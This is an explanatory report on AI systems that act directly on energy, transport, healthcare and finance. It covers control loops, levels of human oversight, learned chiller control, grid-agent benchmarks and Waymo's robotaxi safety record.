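# AI that acts directly on energy, transport, healthcare and finance systems

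## What does it mean for an AI decision to become an action?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system produces outputs such as forecasts, classifications, scores, recommendations and text. An output changes something outside the computer only when someone connects the system to equipment or accounts that act on it, so that a demand forecast starts a generator or a credit score ends a loan application. A coupling is a connection through which an AI system's output changes equipment, accounts or allocations. Energy, transport, healthcare and finance all contain couplings, and engineers in these sectors were automating decisions long before machine learning.

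The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list this influence as the last of seven elements in the definition.

### From measurement to action

In a hypothetical server room, the owner has connected a learned model to the cooling plant. A thermometer measures 27 °C. Software compares the reading with those of other sensors, discards one that looks faulty and estimates the room's true condition. The model, trained on months of past data, predicts that the room will reach 33 °C in twenty minutes if nobody intervenes. The software weighs that prediction against the price of electricity and decides to start a second chiller. It sends a command to a controller, which switches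 on a motor. The motor is the actuator, the component that turns a command into a physical change. The air cools, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats from the changed conditions.

Any of these seven links can fail while the others work. For example, a sensor can stick, a price feed can go stale, or a relay can jam. Developers usually report predictive accuracy, which measures only one of the links.

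The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the older core of this chain. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. In a control loop, a sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target called the set point and sends commands to actuators such as valves, breakers and motors. In an open loop, fixed settings determine the output. In a closed loop, the output feeds back into the input, and in manual mode people control the system entirely. Loops can also be nested, so that one loop's result becomes another's set point, and their cycles range from milliseconds to minutes. An AI system can therefore act without controlling an actuator directly, because if it writes the set point, an ordinary controller will adjust the process to match.

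Many AI decisions take effect through a change to a record, such as a ledger or a waiting list, that reallocates money, power, beds or care. A bank's software uses an applicant's payment history to predict repayment and refuses credit, for example, or a hospital's software ranks patients for a scarce bed. Errors in these decisions can be harder to detect than errors in physical actions. A chiller that fails to start soon leaves a hot room and sets off an alarm, but a lender that turns away a reliable borrower never sees the repayments that would have exposed the mistake, so the system gets no new measurement for the people it wrongly refused. The distinction is less clear in electricity, where a decision about who receives power has a physical effect within moments.

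### Four levels of authority

A system's authority is the set of actions it may carry out, including their permitted size, speed and duration. Researchers have long graded how much say a person keeps over each action, which is one part of authority. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI systems by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operating undersea equipment. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, gives a similar scale, from no assistance to action without human intervention. A scale with four levels is enough for most purposes.

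| Level | What the software does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Offers one or more recommendations | Nothing happens |
| Action after approval | Prepares an action and waits for consent | Nothing happens |
| Action unless vetoed | Announces an action and a time limit | The action goes ahead |
| Closed-loop control | Measures, decides and acts repeatedly | The actions continue |

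The biggest step is from requiring human approval to allowing only a human veto, because a distracted operator or a dropped connection then lets the action go ahead instead of blocking it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) makes a similar distinction between a human "in the loop", whose approval is part of the decision, and a human "on the loop", who supervises and can override. The human on the loop may have less power than a veto would give, since the chance to intervene can come after the action has begun. In a further mode, "in command", people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds within which the AI operates.

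One system can have different levels of automation for different functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is about which functions designers should automate and how far. It separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bedside monitor might do the first two on its own and leave the rest to a nurse.

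AI agents, which use an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal, can move between levels of autonomy within a single job. At the "approver" level of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the agent asks for its user's input only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential step. Much depends on how the agent recognises a consequential step, because it will not ask for consent to a step it classes as routine. At the "observer" level, the user has activity logs and an emergency off switch.

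Guidance differs on how much authority to give automation in risky tasks. The FAA recommends that automation only suggest a preferred option when a task involves greater uncertainty and risk. Sharma and Pursiainen assign full automation to some very dangerous work, such as stopping cascading electrical failures, because people are physically too slow for it, provided that the design itself assures safety. When a task is both risky and too fast for people, they must exercise their judgement beforehand, through the limits that engineers build into the system.

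### When advice works like a command

A system described as advisory can still count as making a decision under EU law. A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private company that scores consumers' creditworthiness. When she questioned SCHUFA, it replied that it only informed its business partners and that they made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a legal news article, identifies the factual basis for the ruling, which was that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", even with people in the process.

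The German court that referred the case also worried that applicants could be left without an explanation. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not have the information. The judgment's phrase "mathematical and statistical procedures" covers both learned models and fixed formulas, and the argument about authority applies to both.

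People who almost always agree with a system may still be reviewing its advice carefully. If a system gives good advice in 98 of 100 cases, a careful reviewer accepts 98 recommendations and rejects two. A reviewer who accepts all 100 has almost the same agreement rate but catches neither error. The test is whether reviewers reject the bad advice. This is hard because of automation bias, which the FAA divides into failing to notice a problem that the automation missed and accepting the automation's output without cross-checking. According to the same FAA chapter, early training may reduce the second error among new users, but it may do less for the first error or for experts.

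A team that builds an "advisory" tool may leave out the limits and fallback it would expect to give a controller. A fallback is the simpler controller, manual procedure or safe state that takes over when the AI cannot be relied on. If staff follow every recommendation the tool makes, the result is a closed loop without these protections.

### Where AI sits in an industrial network

How easily an AI output reaches an actuator depends partly on where in the network the software runs. Engineers commonly describe industrial sites with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels from the physical process up to the business office. In 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partner bodies issued guidance that matches AI uses to each level.

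| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models for spotting anomalies, balancing loads or holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
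| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow and data analysis |

Predictive models are mostly at levels 0 to 3, and large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to prompts, are mostly at levels 4 and 5. Most entries describe advice, except at level 1, where a small model can run inside the controller.

Placing an AI system at a higher level protects the control network only while data flows one way, out of that network. A language model at level 4 that only reads exported data cannot open a valve. If it also has a standing connection back into the control network, it may be able to, whatever level its server is on. The agencies therefore prefer designs that send data out of the control network without leaving a persistent way in.

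### What learned software changes

Most industrial automation follows rules that a person wrote. Ladder logic, a common way of programming controllers, consists of conditions such as "if the tank is full and the pump is running, stop the pump". An engineer who finds the pump running at the wrong moment can trace the fault to a line. A machine-learning model instead derives its behaviour from examples. It can capture non-linear relationships among many variables that nobody could write down, but because nobody wrote them down, an engineer can't trace an error to a line. CISA and ASD's ACSC list slower diagnosis, harder audits and drift among the consequences for operators. Drift is the loss of accuracy as conditions move away from those in the training data, and a change to a plant's production process can cause it even if the model stays the same.

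A system's goal can be uncertain. Developers may state an objective explicitly, such as a cost to minimise, but the European Commission notes that objectives can also be implicit, arising from the training data and showing only in the system's behaviour. A system may also keep learning in use, so the same input can later produce a different result. The AI Act's definition of an AI system does not require such learning, so a model with frozen weights still counts.

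The third difference is the range of tasks. A ladder-logic routine stops one pump, while a language model accepts almost any request in words. Developers usually build some randomness into the model, so it can give different answers to the same question. An agent has the same flexibility in choosing which actions to take. The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

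The label "AI" is a poor guide to how a system's decisions become actions. The agencies classify ladder logic as non-machine-learning AI. The European Commission excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people, but includes expert systems that reason from knowledge encoded by human specialists. To understand a failure, it is more useful to ask whether the software that made the decision was learned or rule-based.

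### How an accurate reading can produce a bad controller

Some failures need no learning and no error of measurement. Let x be the gap in degrees between a room's temperature and its target. At each step a controller corrects the gap by k times its size, so that

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t).

The gain, k, is the strength of the correction. With k = 1.5 the controller overshoots, but the room still settles because each step multiplies the gap by −0.5. The room settles with any gain between 0 and 2.

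Now let the reading arrive one step late:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

If a gap of 10 has already lasted one step, the first correction subtracts 15 and leaves −5, as before. At the next step, the controller still uses the old reading of 10, so it subtracts another 15 even though the room is already too cold, and the gap becomes −20.

| Step | Gap, current reading | Gap, reading one step old |
|---|---|---|
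| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −5 | −5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −20 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 17.5 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 36.25 |

Solutions of the delayed equation behave like powers of z, where z² − z + k = 0. The product of the two roots is k. When k exceeds 1/4, the roots form a complex pair, each of magnitude √k, and the solutions oscillate. When k exceeds 1, the oscillations grow, by about 22% a step on average at k = 1.5.

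MIT OpenCourseWare's *Control*, a textbook chapter, analyses the same delayed loop in a motor that positions a robot arm. The arm settles fastest at a gain of k = 1/4, where the error roughly halves each step. If the sensor delay grows by one step at that gain, the arm oscillates and its swings shrink to only about 0.77 of their size each step. Inertia in the motor halves the gain at which the original loop becomes unstable, from 1 to 1/2. Lowering the gain restores stability, but a very low gain loses most of the benefit of feedback.

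Every reading in the failing column was exact when the sensor took it, so a test of the sensor would find nothing wrong. A test of a model's accuracy would also miss the problem if the model's estimate was perfect but reached the controller late. Delay is a risk with AI because large models take time to compute and often run on distant servers. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI may fail to meet the strict timing requirements of control systems. Waiting for a person to approve each correction adds further delay.

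### What sets the stakes

How fast an AI acts determines whether anyone can step in. The agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. NIST points out that speed also protects, because some processes need faster and more regular responses than people can reliably give.

Some actions are easier to reverse than others, even within a sector. A bank can reverse a mistaken transfer, though perhaps not before the account holder misses a rent payment. A pump that delivers too much insulin cannot remove the excess, and the remedy is a second treatment with its own risks.

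Reach is the number of people, devices or accounts that one decision affects. A faulty model in one building's thermostat makes that building too cold, but the same model in a hundred thousand thermostats can shift demand on a power grid, even if no device exceeds its authority.

The last property is whether the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can rest without causing harm. NIST expects control systems to detect unsafe conditions and trigger a move to safe ones, which is possible only if a safe state exists. The server room has one, because running every chiller at full power only wastes electricity. A car in the fast lane of a motorway cannot safely stop there, and a ventilator cannot safely switch itself off. Where stopping is dangerous, the fallback has to keep the process running. If the fallback is a person, the FAA requires that taking over not depend on manual skills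 that the automation may have eroded.

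## Where does AI act in power systems, and where does it only advise?

An electricity grid stores almost no energy in its wires, so generation has to match demand from moment to moment. Several layers of control keep the two in balance, the fastest working in milliseconds and the slowest planning a day or more ahead. These speeds largely determine where a person can approve an action before it happens.

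### How much time each layer leaves

| Layer | Timescale | What happens | Room for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | Milliseconds | Relays detect a short circuit and open breakers | None during the event |
| Frequency control | Seconds | Generators and batteries adjust their output to steady the grid | None for single corrections |
| Dispatch | Minutes | The grid operator tells power stations how much to produce | Enough to review or override |
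| Scheduling | A day ahead | Operators and markets choose which plants will run | Enough to compare plans |

Engineers mostly build the two fastest layers from fixed rules. A simple protection relay, for example, opens a breaker when the current exceeds a preset limit.

A short calculation shows why frequency control cannot wait for approval. When a power station fails, the remaining generators cover the gap by giving up some of the energy in their spinning parts. They slow down, and the grid's frequency falls with them. Just after the failure, the rate of change is approximately

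df/dt = −f₀·ΔP / 2H,

where f₀ is the normal frequency and ΔP is the missing power as a fraction of the generators' total capacity. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines' stored energy could supply full output. On a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds, losing 5% of capacity makes the frequency fall by about 0.31 Hz each second. Without automatic correction, it would drop a full hertz, far outside its normal range, in a little over three seconds.

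The slower layers of grid operation leave people time to review decisions, but AI can still influence those decisions without controlling any equipment. *AI for the Grid*, by the US think tank CSIS, describes connecting AI forecasts of weather and renewable generation to the tools operators use to plan and run the grid. If scheduling software accepts such a forecast without a human check, the forecast helps determine which power plants start the next day.

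### Learned control of cooling plants

Some of the best-documented cases of learned software controlling equipment directly are in the buildings that use electricity. In 2016, a Google DeepMind system recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff, and by 2018 a later system applied the settings itself. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes adapting the later system to two commercial sites with the building-management company Trane Technologies. Reinforcement learning trains software through the rewards that follow its actions, in this case for using less energy.

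*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it is. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one used in the data-centre system, but most of them worked at DeepMind or Google, so this is the company's own account.

Each site had a chiller plant, which cools water for the air-conditioning. A rule-based program normally chose the settings. Every five minutes the learned system read 50 measurements and proposed values for up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. The plant's ordinary controllers still applied those values.

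To choose an action, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations that obeyed fixed limits on the settings. Ten neural networks then predicted each combination's effect on energy use and on the plant's sensor readings. For a reading that had to stay below a limit u, the software kept a combination only if

μ + σ ≤ u,

where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose that water must stay below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.2 °F. With a σ of 0.5 the action passes, but with a σ of 1 it fails, although the average is the same. The software usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a similar penalty for disagreement. In 5% of decisions it tried a promising but uncertain action in order to learn from the result.

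The facility managers and engineers wrote 59 constraints on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings. The software chose the actions, so it could guarantee that they met their constraints, but it could keep the sensor readings within theirs only as far as its predictions were right. The engineers left one important decision, how many chillers to run, to hand-written rules, because chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours and the model's predictions covered only the next 15 minutes.

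The live tests lasted three months at each site. The learned system and the rule-based program alternated daily, and the researchers discarded data from the two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned system used about 9% less energy at a university and 13% less at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. These figures cover only the chiller plant, not the whole building. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was already running near its maximum. Trane had tuned the rule-based program beforehand, which made it a stronger baseline, but two sites over one season are weak evidence about buildings in general.

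The researchers found one problem that an ordinary accuracy test would have missed. The old program had rarely varied some settings, so a model trained on its records could predict energy use well while ignoring those settings. Such a model is useless for control because its predictions don't show which action is better. The team caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the prediction changed as engineers expected. They later trained only on data from the learned system's own operation, even though the old program had produced about ten times as much.

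The rule-based program ran the plant by default, and the learned system took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the rule-based program if the learned system broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or found no permissible action. Staff at either company could also turn the learned system off, and Trane had to flip the switch again before it could return. The building's own safety checks could alter a command at any time.

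### Batteries and virtual power plants

A grid battery can earn money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive. Its bidding software forecasts prices and sends offers to a market. When the market accepts an offer, the battery's controller carries it out. A market with five-minute prices has 288 intervals a day, too many for an owner to approve one by one, so the owner sets limits instead.

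Some energy is lost in storage. If a battery returns a fraction η of the energy it takes in, a trade covers its energy cost only when the selling price exceeds the buying price divided by η. With η = 0.85, electricity bought at €30 per megawatt-hour has to sell for more than €35.29. If the software expects an evening price of €60 and the price turns out to be €32, selling anyway loses €2.80 on each megawatt-hour bought. Under a rule against selling below €36, the battery would hold the electricity until the price rose. The battery responds to an accepted bid in the same way whether the forecast behind it comes from a learned model or from a fixed routine such as charging every night.

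A virtual power plant applies this arrangement to many small devices, such as home batteries, thermostats and car chargers. One operator coordinates them as if they were a single power station. If 50,000 homes each have a 5-kilowatt battery, one command can control 250 megawatts of power.

*AI in the Power Sector*, an overview from the trade publication Utility Dive, reports that utilities already use deep learning to coordinate small energy resources and to adjust customers' consumption to suit the grid (demand response). The overview does not specify how much authority the models have, so some may only supply forecasts to a person or a fixed-rule dispatcher.

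Data centres are becoming adjustable loads. A demonstration in Arizona cut energy use by 25% over three hours, according to early results reported by Utility Dive. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes proof-of-concept trials in which AI data centres adjusted their own consumption during peaks while protecting priority work. NVIDIA sells the chips used in such centres, so it has an interest in showing that the centres can connect to the grid sooner.

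The research organisation RAND modelled what customer-side control could be worth to a whole grid during one bitterly cold week in Europe. Its researchers compared three uses of AI:

| AI use | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Load reduction: running heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more efficiently | Energy reserves more than doubled and average costs fell by about 10% |
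| Load shifting: moving consumption to cheaper hours | Little effect on prices, but better reserves and fewer sharp swings in demand |
| Automatic control of wind-farm turbines | Almost no savings |

Load reduction resembles the chiller trials, but the two results of about 10% measure different things. Luo and colleagues measured electricity saved at two plants, while RAND calculated average costs across a simulated system. RAND simulated a week when the grid was under strain and each unit of saved demand was worth more than usual, so its result is weak evidence of savings over a mild year. The result also assumes that the AI works as intended, and RAND's researchers warned that the AI could behave erratically in emergencies that its training data barely covered.

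### Control rooms

Language models and AI agents mostly advise in grid control rooms. California's grid operator, the California ISO, uses a group of agents daily to review outages, the periods when owners take power stations or lines out of service. The operator, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, receives more than 500 new outage requests for generation and 200 for transmission a day. About 3,000 outages are active at any time.

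*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes the system in detail. Its author, Khuhro, is an executive at OATI, which built the system with the operator. One agent writes a nightly report that flags unusual requests, another answers questions about operating procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change. Some of the agents start work without a person's prompt, but human reviewers keep final authority over the requests and can see the evidence behind each recommendation.

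Staff take around 40 hours in total to review a day's outages, or roughly three and a half minutes per new request. The agents analyse more than 500 requests in under eight minutes, about a second each. Khuhro gives no rate of missed conflicts, which matters more for reliability than speed does. If reviewers start looking closely only at flagged requests, an outage the agents wrongly pass could get less attention than before. Speakers on the same panel recommended comparing AI outputs with classical methods and keeping people in the process as a second defence against missed events.

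*GridMind* (Jin and Kim, 2025), from the US government's Argonne National Laboratory, limits what the language model has to do by connecting it to conventional engineering programs. An operator asks a question in ordinary language, and the model chooses which program to run and explains the result. One program finds a low-cost pattern of generation that stays within the network's limits. Another performs N-1 analysis, which checks whether the grid could survive the loss of any single component.

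According to *GridMind*, a feature article from Argonne National Laboratory, all of the GridMind system's numerical results come from tested tools. The system gave correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model the researchers tried. This consistency is less surprising given that the same solvers do the arithmetic each time. The language model can still choose the wrong study or misread the operator's question, and test grids lack the stale and conflicting data of a live control room.

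Federal research money is going mainly to prototypes. On 22 July 2026, the US Department of Energy announced 278 projects under its Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science. The trade magazine POWER reports that nearly all are Phase I projects, which test whether an approach merits further investment. A Brookhaven National Laboratory team has trained models on grid data instead of text, and its lead scientist claims they can speed up studies for connecting new data centres by up to a thousand times.

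The project closest to live switching, led by Siemens Energy, would rank ways to reconfigure the network and relieve congestion. Operators would review every recommendation before acting on it. The project's first phase will produce an open-source prototype for comparison with traditional methods.

### Contests on simulated grids

The Siemens project concerns topology control, or changing how a network's lines connect. Electricity divides among all available paths, so opening a switch or regrouping lines at a substation can move power away from an overloaded line without new construction. The number of possible configurations grows very quickly with the size of the network, which makes machine learning attractive for this problem.

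Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of contests that began in 2019, gave learned controllers full authority over a simulated grid. *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) describes how the software had to operate the grid for several days in five-minute steps. The organisers judged it on ten secret scenarios, so teams could not win by memorising the test. Participants also tried expert systems and tree search, but reinforcement learning achieved the best results.

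The first network used in the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions had 20 lines, 11 loads and 5 generators. The 2020 network had 59 lines, 37 loads and 22 generators, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). One 2020 competition had separate tracks for robustness and adaptability. The same four teams, from Baidu, Huawei, State Grid of China and Geirina, led both tracks in the same order, and the first two had little experience of power systems. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a retrospective on that competition, also reports that agents became more robust when they trained against a simulated opponent.

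These results show that learned software can handle long sequences of switching decisions, but not that it could run a real grid, where the network is far larger, measurements can be wrong and a failed experiment cuts off customers. The contests also used five-minute steps, which match the timescale of dispatch, so they did not test the faster layers.

### What grid agents can do in tests

Language-model agents are tested differently because their job is to carry out an engineer's study. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) notes that the use of these agents in power systems has grown rapidly, but that there is no settled way to evaluate them. Two related benchmarks from June 2026 give the first detailed scores.

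*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find the most dangerous pairs of line failures on a standard 39-bus test grid (a bus is a point where lines meet). The grid had 46 candidate branches, which make 1,035 possible pairs. An agent could check only 80 pairs with an exact calculation and then had to report the 20 worst. A hidden program that had calculated every pair scored the reports, giving credit only for pairs the agent had checked. The researchers repeated the test under eight operating conditions.

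| Method | Share of the 20 worst pairs reported and checked | Severity of the worst pair found, relative to the true worst |
|---|---|---|
| Rank by how heavily loaded the lines are | 51.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.0% | 96.1% |
| Mix of three rankings | 22.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8.1% | 90.3% |
| Random choice | 7.9% | 93.2% |
| Command-R | 1.9% | 95.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.3% | 83.0% |

GPT-5.5 did best among the language models but worse than a simple ranking by load. That ranking was one of its tools, so the agent could have matched the top score by running the tool and checking the first 80 pairs. GPT-5.5's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight conditions. Command-R found 13.1% of the worst pairs but formally submitted a report in only one of the eight conditions.

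Finding a danger and reducing it were separate tasks. One scripted method adjusted generation in advance and lowered the average severity of the worst cases by 7.7%. No language-model agent tried this kind of remedy. The simulation used a simplified grid model without voltage limits, and its developers do not present the scores as a final ranking of models.

The agents did better on the narrower tasks in *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026), a companion benchmark on how a grid behaves in the seconds after a disturbance. The first task was to repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant. The researchers had set four controller gains far too high, so the simulated plant oscillated and failed all eight quality tests. An agent could change only those gains and had five attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten runs, usually by cutting the gains to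 about a tenth of their starting values on the first attempt. The smaller Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine.

In the second task, agents received ten possible short circuits lasting from 20 to 200 milliseconds. They had to use records of similar cases to choose the three most dangerous, simulate those three and test a limited set of remedies. The most dangerous short circuit lasted 160 milliseconds and made the grid unstable, while two that lasted 200 milliseconds did not, so ranking by duration would have failed.

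| Model | Successful runs out of ten | Median time, minutes and seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 5:43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 5:45 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7:05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 7:22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 11:47 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0 | None |

Most failures by the two weakest models came from mistakes in operating the simulation program, not from misjudging the faults. Even the fastest model's median run lasted about 2,000 times as long as the most dangerous fault, so protection systems have to clear faults, though such agents can help engineers prepare for them.

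Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap in scores between the benchmarks. Choosing three faults from ten with a prescribed procedure leaves less room for poor search than choosing 80 checks from 1,035. A live grid also needs limits on which actions an agent may take, and those limits belong in safety gates outside the model.

Advisory agents can also affect operations through the models that engineers rely on. *TuneBench* (Pomarico and Tessitore, 2026) tests agents on adjusting simplified models of grid equipment until the models reproduce measured behaviour. Transmission operators use such models to assess whether the grid is secure. If an agent calibrates one badly, operators could allow too much power through a line, even though the agent doesn't control any equipment.

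### What regulators know about current use

Public knowledge of how utilities use AI is still limited. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) recommended that energy companies tell regulators in good faith when they intend to deploy it. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose the policies that govern it. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) reports that utilities must file twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days.

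*New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) describes an order that opened an inquiry, although its headline calls it an audit. Concern about growing dependency prompted the inventory of AI uses, but the regulators had no measurement of how badly a utility would cope if its AI failed. The uses they had already identified include predicting outages, finding spare capacity for large customers and analysing drone images of vegetation. None of these, as described, operates grid equipment.

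Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel have asked the state's utility regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that they want details of each AI system, including its level of human oversight. The attorney general said his office knew the utilities were using AI, but the extent of that use was not public.

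## What have driverless vehicles shown about AI acting in traffic?

The software in a driverless taxi, or robotaxi, has more authority than most AI on the power grid. It steers and brakes in closed-loop control, often with nobody in the car who could take over. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, which runs about 4,500 driverless cars in US cities.

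### The driving chain

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a cyclist who is about to pass a parked van. Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, supply the data. Perception software turns the data into labelled objects. Tracking software links those objects from one moment to the next, so the cyclist stays in the car's model of the street even while the van hides her. Prediction software estimates what each road user will do. It might give an 80% chance that the cyclist will swing out around the van. Planning software compares possible paths and speeds and picks a combination, which controllers turn into braking and steering. The cycle repeats several times a second.

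Developers generally train the perception and prediction models on recorded driving, while planning often combines learned software with hand-written rules. *Autonomous Vehicles and Vulnerable Road-Users*, a study of crash data from two countries, notes that even a car with excellent sensors can be limited by the algorithms that interpret their data, or by too little computing power to interpret it in time.

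Lost time becomes distance on the road. A car travelling at speed v stops in

d = v·t + v²/2a,

where t is the delay before the brakes act and a is the deceleration. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), with hard braking of 7 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the car needs about 75 metres. Every extra second spent waiting for a person to approve the braking would add 29 metres.

The chain can also work quickly and still not prevent a collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the company's statement in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026), the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Because a moving car's energy rises with the square of its speed, the car had at most about an eighth of its original energy when it hit the child, who had minor injuries.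 Waymo claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child harder, but two federal agencies are investigating, and the fast braking does not settle whether the car should have been driving slower near a school.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

When the software can't find a safe way to continue, it usually stops the car. How safe that is depends on where the car is. On a 65 mph road, a human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 104 metres to avoid a stationary car, and a bend or a lorry can easily hide the car until the driver is closer than that. Pulling over somewhere safer requires working sensors, predictions and plans, so the more of these that have failed, the fewer places the car can reach before it stops.

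In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car without passengers stopped inside a railway crossing as a train went by. Waymo called this a controlled stop more than 2.5 metres before the tracks, but Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train* notes that Texas tells drivers to stop at least 15 feet (about 4.6 metres) away.

Another Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026) reports that the ambulance had to take another route and that a police officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving. The head of the local ambulance service told CBS News that he did not believe the delay had affected any patient, since other crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds (*Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*). Waymo said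 the car had been making a U-turn to clear the way.

### The safety record

Waymo's own researchers produced the main peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), summarises them. Kusano and colleagues (2024) studied 7.1 million miles without a human driver and found an 80% lower rate of crashes with a reported injury and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes. A 2025 study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living conditions, quotes these results from it:

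| Crash type | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 93% |
| Pedestrians | 92% |
| Cyclists | 82% |
| Motorcyclists | 82% |
| Side impact | 74% |

Waymo has since published figures on its data hub for about 271 million driverless miles in five areas through June 2026. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse, a difference of 55 crashes, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, a difference of 357.

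The first pair of numbers implies about 58 serious crashes for human drivers over the same distance and about three for Waymo. Chance can greatly affect a count that small. If crashes happen independently, a count of three is compatible with a true average from 0.6 to 8.8 at the usual 95% confidence level, which puts the reduction between about 85% and 99%. The airbag figure is based on roughly 78 crashes where human drivers would have had 435, so its interval is narrower, from about 78% to 86%. Both intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat the human benchmark as exact.

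Results for single cities can be weaker than they look. Waymo (2026) reports no serious crashes in Atlanta over more than 5.4 million miles, where human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 such crashes. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. The 86% reduction in crashes with any injury, which was statistically significant, is better evidence.

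The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, reached similar conclusions in July 2026. It found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco.

The gap between cities may come from the benchmark rather than the driving. Waymo reports even minor contact, while many human crashes never reach a police report. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes and police record 40 of them, while driverless cars have 20 over the same distance, all reported. The true reduction is 80%, but a comparison with police records shows only 50%. Researchers adjust for unreported crashes, so their results depend partly on how many they estimate are missing. EVwire, a trade publication on electric vehicles, reports that Waymo's figures cover surface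 streets and not freeways.

Insurance claims data don't depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that one study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent human-driven models with modern driver assistance, so older cars in the overall comparison explain little of the difference.

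*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares only the mix of crash types, which avoids the problem of counting miles. If total crashes fall by 80% and intersection crashes fall by 96%, intersection crashes shrink to a fifth of their former share. The change in mix that the paper finds is consistent with Waymo's results, but it can't show that total crashes per mile have fallen.

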